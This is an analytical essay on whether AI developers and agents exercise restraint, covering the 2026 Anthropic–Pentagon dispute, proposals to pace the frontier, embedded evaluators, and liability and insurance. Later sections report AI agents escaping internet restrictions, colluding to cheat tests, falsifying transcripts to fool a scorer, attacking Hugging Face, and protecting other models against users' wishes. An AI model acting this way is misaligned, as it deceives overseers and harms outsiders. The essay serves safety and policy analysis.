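In February 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to accept new terms for military use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that the company could lose its contracts and be designated a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a firm out of defence programmes. Anthropic kept these restrictions despite the threat, though in the same week competition led it to drop its promise to stop training.

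The department carried out the threat. Hours later, Axios reports, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics noted that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

The dispute reached the courts within weeks, and Dubach mentions a federal injunction in March.

Consumers reacted differently from the government. In the days after the refusal, Claude rose to the top of the download chart in Apple's App Store. A chart position shows how many people installed an app compared with other apps that week, but not how many stayed or paid. If the lost government work was worth $100 million a year, about 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would replace that revenue, a plausible number for a popular app. But the designation could do more damage than that, because defence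 contractors may also have to stop using Claude.

This episode is probably the strongest evidence that restraint can win customers, because the refusal was public, easy to understand and clearly expensive. It is much weaker evidence that rivals copy restraint. OpenAI signed before anyone could know how consumers would react, so their reaction can't have affected that decision. But every developer saw that the government could punish a refusal and quickly find another supplier.

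In Boyd and Richerson's model, large enough penalties can stabilise any norm, whatever its effects. Here the government penalised the company that set limits. If it keeps treating a supplier's limits as a security risk, developers that depend on public contracts will have reason to set fewer limits.

The refusal also protected Americans more clearly than foreigners, though limits on autonomous weapons may save foreign lives. Americans include Anthropic's staff and many of its customers, so the limit on domestic surveillance is weak evidence of how the company would treat outsiders with no influence over it.

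### Removing a dangerous skill

A developer could also show restraint by making its model worse at something dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a company removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse, and the model then scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%.

If the company's previous model scored 30%, the new one achieves five-sixths of the possible improvement. A model that scores 80% may still be very useful to an attacker.

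The company might also have commercial reasons, such as avoiding blame for attacks. But many of the potential victims will never buy anything from it, so the removal could count as ethical restraint.

If the company published both scores, rivals could see how much capability the removal took away, which would give them an unusually clear example to follow. But if the company also released the model's parameters, anyone with enough computing power could try to train the missing skills back in, and the restraint would last only in the copies whose owners chose to keep it.

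## The 2026 attempt by rival developers to slow down together

If rival developers all delay their models by the same amount, none falls behind the others. In 2026 the leading American developers publicly discussed a joint slowdown, and some took first steps towards it.

### What the employees asked for

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It adds that society might need the option to "buy time", but that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress.

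The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and oversight that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

Senior leaders signed too, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. So people who direct research at rival companies were saying that competition limited what their own companies could do. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

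John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement could help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, whether two companies race can depend on what each expects the other to do. A public statement by senior people at both companies could change those expectations. But signing required no sacrifice, so a company that intended to keep racing could have let its staff sign too.

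### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to its task.

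Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now use current models to learn what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believes that if researchers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk.

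The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
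3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators could let rivals confirm that a company has slowed down, though they don't slow it down themselves. Evaluators inside a company could also see its unreleased models, where Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests cheating would be most tempting.

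According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. He considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still.

### Nine hours of agreement

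Three rivals endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published it at 10 a.m. on a Saturday. About an hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers need to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

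Musk's support was the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown. The three posts made it harder for the companies to oppose pacing later, but none included a date, a length of delay or a limit on training, so a company could carry on as before without breaking a specific promise.

Altman also announced that OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do. Giving up a large, early stock-market listing is a bigger sacrifice than posting a supportive message, but it is still weak evidence of restraint, because a company can have several reasons to postpone a listing and mention only the most admirable one.

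### Evaluators inside the companies

Altman called the plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, ABC News reports. Both companies have since started embedding evaluators. In its October update on independent evaluators, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the kind of access employees have. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

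The companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Companies need some protection for their trade secrets, but even a short delay could matter, because a report published after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

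Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but METR can't call on legal penalties as a government examiner can. Its main power is to tell the public what it has found.

### OpenAI's pause

The broadest pause followed a security failure at OpenAI and was not part of a joint plan. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (Prokerala, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was the second time the company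 had paused training after a security failure.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had proposed a way for rivals to respond to such events together. A developer whose model failed an evaluation for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would resume once they had analysed the danger and met safety thresholds. A developer that pauses alone falls behind because it looked for a problem and reported it, and a company that expects this has less reason to look. A joint pause removes much of that disadvantage.

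Anthropic's later delay began two months after OpenAI's incident and wasn't a joint pause of this kind. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei described it as proactive.

### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on September 29 President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The audits are to be independent. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the companies agreed on protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

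Amodei regards the accord as support for measures similar to embedded evaluators. But it did little to advance the other half of the plan, slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same event.

*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. However, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. A signatory that ignored the accord would therefore risk embarrassment more than punishment.

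### The proposals of November 30

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap.

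Anthropic also moved technical employees from its main capability teams to safety and security work. Dozens had moved in recent months, and more than 100 others were following, including some of the most senior. This may slow the company more than the delay does, because the delay has a set end date and the researchers may not return to capability work.

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving later models. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would cover about 8% of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover a third to a half. Older models could continue automated research even during the longer wait.

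In the same essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- evaluators must work inside the companies
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement
- developers must pace the frontier

Amodei would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, so the rules would apply long before a release. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. This is stronger than Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law.

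OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, later that day. In it, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue that AI should increase people's power over their own lives. They give this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose "evolving limits" on the gap in capability. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

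In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. But later training can make a model much better at hacking without improving how well it predicts ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss some of the most dangerous progress.

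Downes is right that an evolving limit restrains nobody until someone sets a figure and decides who may change it. OpenAI's second principle is more promising because a developer that can't show sufficient safeguards would have to wait. That principle resembles the safety frameworks the companies already had, so its value depends on whether someone other than the developer judges the safeguards.

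By early December the main measures had reached different stages:

| Measure | Announced | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | September 12 | Begun |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | September | Begun, with agreements in November |
| OpenAI's pause | September | Begun, with OpenAI judging when to resume |
| Audits and board oversight under the accord | September 29 | Promised |
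| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | November 30 | Begun, on Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | November 30 | Promised for each new frontier model |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | November 30 | Proposed |
| Amodei's five principles for federal law | November 30 | Proposed |

No entry in the table is marked "verified", because the evidence for each pause or delay comes from the company that paused or delayed. Embedded evaluators could provide independent evidence. For example, METR could report whether Anthropic delayed pretraining until January.

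Constantin reports that the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind publicly credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini model. Anthropic wanted to slow that process, but Google broke no commitment, because Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction without promising a limit.

### Why wait for the government?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season manoeuvre. Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape rules to suit themselves. Large developers might welcome expensive audits, for example, if smaller competitors couldn't afford them.

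The challenge fairly tests whether the companies will give anything up, and they have partly met it. OpenAI paused within two weeks, though after an incident of its own, and Anthropic delayed pretraining without having had one. The same test applies to Musk and Hassabis, whose endorsements alone don't meet it.

But a company that refuses to slow down alone may still sincerely want everyone to slow down. In the four-player public goods game, a player can prefer a rule that makes all four contribute and still keep their own unit when there is no such rule. The employees described their companies' situation similarly. Sacks's test can therefore show that a company is willing to sacrifice, but failing it doesn't prove that its concern is fake.

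### Self-interest and the lack of penalties

Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. The endorsements came 51 days before the midterm elections. Members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

An extra month of security work protects people even if a company's motives for the delay are selfish. But motives affect how long restraint will last. A company that slows down because it fears a harsher law is closer to obeying a threat than to showing ethical restraint, and it has a reason to speed up again when the threat recedes.

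Penalties would make the motive matter less, but neither the accord nor the companies' own pledges include serious penalties. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions fell when the students could not fine one another. Developers can observe one another better than those anonymous students could, and they have reputations to protect, but they have no agreed way to penalise a company that secretly keeps training.

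In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the preferred option is for the government to enforce a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would check. For example, each company could be required to keep the existential risk it causes below 1% per month. This would limit the danger directly rather than through a proxy such as computing power, but the project acknowledges that such a system would take longer to prepare and might be hard to run competently.

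The example also shows how much the choice of figure matters. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. If five companies each ran that risk independently, their combined risk over the year would be about 45%. A monthly limit that sounds strict for one company could therefore still allow the industry as a whole to be very dangerous.

### The lead over China

Amodei accepts that American developers can't slow down indefinitely while Chinese developers continue at full speed. If the Americans slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", which he considers a serious danger to national security.

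Suppose American developers lead by eight months, since GLM-5.3 took at most that long to nearly match Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers at full speed, the lead would disappear after 16 months. The Americans would make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they would gain eight extra months for safety work and could gain no more without falling behind. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which by this estimate a slowdown among American developers alone can't provide.

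Amodei supports two ways to get more time. Export controls could lengthen the lead over China by limiting its access to advanced chips, and an agreement with China could slow both sides. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares such an agreement to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

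The two policies may also work against each other, because a government denied chips has less reason to trust a proposal to slow down. Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China in September. The White House has since agreed on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could build some trust, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

The estimate could also be too pessimistic. Chinese developers that learn from American models would have less to copy if American progress slowed, so their own progress might slow too. A slowdown gains more time the more they depend on copying, and less as they produce more of their own research.

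### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers would then get less and pay more. An agreement between developers to delay their models could look like such a deal even if its purpose was safety. Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

This is an obstacle to an agreement like the one among Californian water users, which bound nobody until most rights holders had signed. A similar contract would protect developers from having to go first, but it would also be an explicit agreement to slow down.

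Antitrust law is a much weaker excuse for doing nothing. A company doesn't need its rivals' agreement to test a model for longer, admit evaluators or postpone its own training. Altman said that OpenAI needed neither legislation nor an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The law mainly hinders a promise that binds every company at once, which is the part of the plan that would solve the social dilemma.

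### What produced the restraint

Competition partly explains why the developers agreed to admit evaluators. Anthropic committed first, OpenAI promised within days to do the same, and no law required either to do so. OpenAI's promise came before the White House accord, so the accord didn't cause it. This is the kind of imitation expected in a race to the top. But OpenAI also had a security failure to answer for, and admitting evaluators doesn't delay a release.

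Competition mostly discouraged developers from slowing down. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, so caution about a new rule could be part of the reason. Still, the difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a developer might accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

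Investors didn't obviously punish the delay, but they probably didn't reward it much either. Anthropic's shares rose that morning, but judging by the prices Parekh (2026) gives in *AI*, they had already gained at least 10% since falling below $83 the week before. Investors therefore seem to have had other reasons to buy.

Alarm best explains OpenAI's pause, which came a few days after a particular failure. Both of Amodei's reasons for pacing also involve alarm. Staff added to the pressure. The 1,171 signatures came two months before the essay, and ABC News reports that the chief executives reached their consensus after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. Developers compete for such people, so pressure from staff is partly competitive pressure. But the employees had asked for government help because they didn't expect that competition to be enough.

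Expected regulation probably explains much of the timing. The first essay appeared shortly before the midterms. The second came after voters had given Democrats control of both houses of Congress starting in January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders had joined calls for an AI bill. Amodei may still have been sincere, since someone who wants a law would propose it when Congress might pass one.

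Existing companies changed their behaviour, mostly in response to danger and politics. This is not yet selection for restraint, because the eleven weeks between the two essays are too short for careful developers to outgrow careless ones or lose ground to them.

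## Whether the conditions for restraint hold among developers and agents

Careful developers might still outgrow careless ones over several years. Models of cultural group selection suggest this is most likely when there are many groups, the groups stay different from one another, each group keeps most of the benefit of its own restraint, and someone can detect and punish cheating. Developers and agents meet these conditions to very different degrees.

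### A handful of companies

Frontier developers are few and rarely fail. The five that published their first safety frameworks between 2023 and 2025 are all still building models, although xAI is now SpaceXAI. If each had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, one would fail about every four years, and the chance that none failed within five years would be 28%. A company can abandon restraint faster than that. Less than two and a half years after making its promise to stop training, Anthropic dropped it.

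Companies can also gain or lose customers without failing, which speeds up selection. But in a small industry, a company can gain ground because its rivals do worse. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which AI agents must together contribute enough to avert a disaster. When the whole population was a single group of players, selection favoured the model that contributed least, because it earned more than the other players. Groups selected this way reached the target less often than groups chosen at random. Once the population reached seven or eight agents, selection favoured a different model if the risk was moderate or high. The exact population size at which this happened means little, because the winners could change when selection was weak or one of the models was left out. Still, the frontier developers are few enough to resemble the single group.

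Companies become more alike when staff move between them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines previously worked at both. Suppose two equally large companies, one with only restrained staff and the other with none, exchange 10% of their staff each year, and nobody changes their habits. After four years, only 17% of the variance in restraint is between the companies, which is below the 20% that restraint needed in the earlier worked example. Written policies probably preserve differences better than this, because newcomers have to follow their employer's release rules whatever their earlier habits. But rivals copy policies too, and when they copied safety frameworks, they often adopted the document without delaying releases.

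A developer's rivals share much of the benefit of its caution. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that a company pays for all of its safety research while competitors learn from the results. Trout also fears an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that helped turn the public against nuclear power. One AI developer's accident could similarly damage the whole industry, so each developer would like the others to pay for preventing accidents.

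Competition can favour a reckless company even if every company means well. Trout suggests that the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. If five companies' estimates of a risk are normally distributed around the true value, the lowest will be, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations too low.

### What outsiders can see

A serious incident in July 2026 tested whether outsiders can find out what happens inside a developer. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days.

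According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI did not pay the investigators and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the published account. The agreed questions also did not cover whether its safeguards worked. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied on AI agents to read most of it, and those agents ran on a model that had been involved in the incident.

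The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to deceive an automated scorer rather than people. But such records could also mislead anyone who relies on them to detect misconduct. Unlike these investigators, who arrived after the incident, embedded evaluators would at least be present beforehand.

Even a visible breach may go unpunished, because California's fines are small and rivals have no agreed penalty to impose on one another.

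### Many agents on few models

There are far more agents than companies, so luck should matter less. But in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because few organisations can afford to train a leading one. If a trait comes from the model, 3,000 agents running on three models are closer to three tests of that trait than to 3,000. Different prompts can add variety, but a weakness in the model may affect every agent that uses it.

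Developers, customers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban. Hammond and colleagues warn that choosing agents by their performance relative to others may favour aggression, deception and spite, because an agent then benefits when others do worse. This is a plausible extension of theories about animals and people, but it has not been measured in AI. Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing agents with many kinds of partner, since an agent that cooperates with others like itself may behave differently with unfamiliar ones.

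Selection inside a company can oppose selection between companies. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) adds separate terms to the Price equation for people and AI agents within firms, and for their effects on each other. A company could therefore win customers through its careful staff while its managers keep the AI agents that finish the most tasks by cutting corners.

### How agents copy

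Agents can adopt a local norm within hours. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis, and used them to share answers to timed questions. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studied 1,201 usernames that wrote on pages about the test. When the page an agent was editing and recent edits elsewhere favoured different wording, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. Each page therefore developed its own style and kept it as new agents arrived. Two of the conditions for restraint are that groups stay different and that newcomers adopt the local norm, and these agents did well on both.

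The agents did much worse at copying whatever had made a group successful. A page that filled a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers, and whether five or fifty agents had already written there hardly mattered. De Marzo and colleagues used a model in which agents copied recent names and occasionally invented something, and it reproduced how often different parts of usernames appeared. No name in the model was better than any other, so names spread by drift rather than selection. A harmful norm could spread in the same way if the first agents to arrive happened to follow it. Agents may use more judgement about serious misconduct than about usernames, but the study didn't test that.

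People who copy each other's agents also lack information. Willis and colleagues assume that users seldom know the detailed strategy their own assistant follows, so they can't pass it on. Someone could therefore copy a profitable agent without knowing that it profits by harming strangers. Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which crawlers competing to collect training data for their owners overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some offline, so the sites' users lost access.

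Reputation could discourage such behaviour if agents had lasting identities. On the wikis, each agent lasted an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. It chose its own username, usually from parts of names it had just seen. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another, but only 429 of about 63,000 messages had a signature.

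Agents respond to reputation when they can track individuals. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that agents sided with a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, and that one member's scandal reduced what others gave that member but not what they gave the rest of the group. When agents are short-lived, reputation may be better attached to the model or the company running it, because one copy's misconduct is evidence of how other copies might behave, and the company still exists after its agents have stopped.

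### Copies as close relatives

In Hamilton's rule, *r* measures how well one member's altruism predicts the others'. Human groups have to sustain altruism among mostly unrelated members, but copies of a model start out almost identical, so *r* can be close to 1 among copies with similar instructions. Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that an AI agent might sacrifice itself for similar agents, as animals sometimes do for relatives.

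Suppose an agent gives up a task worth 1 unit, and this makes each of its 100 copies 3 percentage points more likely to complete a task worth 1 unit. The copies' expected total gain is 3 units, so the sacrifice satisfies *rb* > *c* if the agent's relatedness to them, *r*, is above one-third. If the plan also takes 50 units from a stranger, the calculation doesn't change, because the agents' relatedness to the stranger is practically zero.

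The Hugging Face incident had this combination of self-sacrifice and harm to outsiders, which made it a case of parochial altruism rather than ethical restraint. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They wanted to appear to have passed a test that many of them couldn't pass honestly. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but gave the others useful information. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined even though they recognised it as unethical, partly because they wanted to help their peers.

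Most of the agents' sacrifices were smaller than Amodei's description of a "fanatically devoted collective" suggests. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) explains that the group recruited agents that were nearing the end of their runs or had seen forbidden answers. Those that had seen answers believed they had already spoiled their results, so they had little left to lose. But at least one agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early. Some agents hesitated, and others pressed them to keep their promises.

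About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, but that doesn't prove they cooperated because they were copies. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and joined in. One researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some settings, an explanation that Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine.

*More than Independent* (2026) tested the effect of kinship more directly. In a quiz where agents could cheat together, both versions of the prompt mentioned other instances of the same agent, but one emphasised that they were "copies of you" with the same weights (internal parameters). With four copies of Google's Gemma model, this emphasis raised collusion by 18 percentage points. With 16 or more, it added less than 5 points, perhaps because 76% to 94% colluded without it. No preregistered test of the idea succeeded. Emphasising that agents are copies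 may help small groups start to cooperate, but it seems unnecessary in large groups.

Agents can also be loyal to agents that are not their copies. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models from several developers acted to protect other models against their users' wishes. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that a model favoured its own group most strongly when its members were AI agents, and suggests that training agents in teams could reinforce this. Rivalry may also reinforce it. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that competition between groups increased cooperation within them for some models, though one model barely distinguished its own group from its rivals. A developer that rewards only teamwork could therefore produce agents that help one another but are dangerous to everyone else.

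### When everyone shares the disaster

Selection can favour careful developers only if recklessness hurts the reckless more than it hurts the careful. Suppose there are 100 developers, each worth 1 unit, and half of them are reckless. In a year, the careful ones grow by 20% and the reckless ones by 40%, but one in five reckless developers has an accident that does damage equal to that developer's entire worth.

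The careful developers are worth 60 units in total and the reckless ones 70, before anyone pays for the 14 units of damage from the ten accidents. Which group ends up worth more depends on who pays for that damage.

| Who bears the 14 units | Careful developers | Reckless developers | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers that had accidents | 60.0 | 56.0 | 51.7% |
| All developers, in proportion to size | 53.5 | 62.5 | 46.2% |
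| People outside the industry | 60.0 | 70.0 | 46.2% |

Careful developers increase their share of the industry only in the first row. In the second, the industry loses just as much, but every company shrinks by the same proportion, so the reckless ones keep the lead they gained by growing faster. A larger shared disaster wouldn't change the careful developers' share, and if it destroyed every company, no careful developer would remain for others to copy.

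In a small industry, luck can hide the danger of recklessness even when the harm falls only on the reckless developer. A single reckless developer with the same 20% risk of an accident each year has a 33% chance of avoiding one for five years. If it did, it would be more than twice as large as a careful rival that started at the same size, and other companies might well copy its methods.

A shared disaster can still change behaviour through fear or foresight. American nuclear companies set up their joint inspection body in 1979, within months of the Three Mile Island accident, because they knew another accident at any plant would hurt them all. But this works only if people are still able to respond after the disaster and do so before the next one.

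### Changing who bears the harm

Liability law can move an accident from the third row of the table to the first by making the developer compensate the victims. In the example, careful developers gain share only if the reckless ones pay more than 10 of the 14 units, or about 71%. Fortune (2026) reports that a company would probably be liable for rogue agents it created, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

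The best evidence that liability can improve safety comes from factories. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as insurers' inspectors and engineers improved safety. Machines and working practices were also changing, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the law.

Liability does less to deter the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. AI vendors also cap their liability by contract, which leaves business customers, and eventually consumers, to bear the remaining losses, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

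Insurance can penalise recklessness before an accident happens. In the example, a reckless developer grows to 1.4 units and has a one-in-five chance of owing 1.4 in damages. A fair premium would be 0.28, leaving it with 1.12, compared with 1.2 for a careful developer. The reckless developer then falls behind every year, however lucky it is. Insurance could therefore make up for the small number of developers.

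This works only if insurers can tell the two kinds of developer apart. If they charge everyone the average premium of 0.14, careful developers end up with 1.06 and reckless ones with 1.26. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues that crude premiums would still slow the industry by making risky activity more expensive. That slowdown could reduce the danger, but it wouldn't select for careful developers.

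Insurers have accurately judged unfamiliar dangers before. Trout reports that early nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. But the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes companies safer. Trout concedes that after cyberattacks, some insurers have supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the insured company so that the findings couldn't become evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of paying damages but made it harder for the company to learn from the attack.

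For now, many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that the industry's standard-setting body introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026. Allen finds that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, and specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. EconoFact reports that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. A company that insures itself has no outside insurer to raise its premium if it becomes careless.

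A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless developers alike, so it gives neither an advantage. Insurers have reason to be cautious, since one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that they own together. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to inspect the others, which would divide the work of enforcement among them. American insurance law already exempts such arrangements from much of antitrust law, although the mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a company.

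Audits don't shift losses by themselves, but they help insurers, courts and customers identify who is careful. Cyber insurers used to rely on annual self-reported questionnaires. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously, which Trout says has helped them overcome their lack of information. In nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants, serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%. Government regulators also inspect those plants, so the figure doesn't show what private audits would achieve alone.

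Procurement rules can cut a reckless developer's revenue without waiting for a court case. A government or large company could buy only from developers that carry insurance or pass an independent audit. Allen argues that building owners, for example, follow fire codes mainly because they can't get insurance otherwise. After September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover that lenders required, and major construction projects stalled. Careful builders suffered along with careless ones, so a procurement rule selects for safety only if careful companies can meet it. Buyers can also punish restraint, as the Pentagon did when it penalised Anthropic for limiting the military use of its models.
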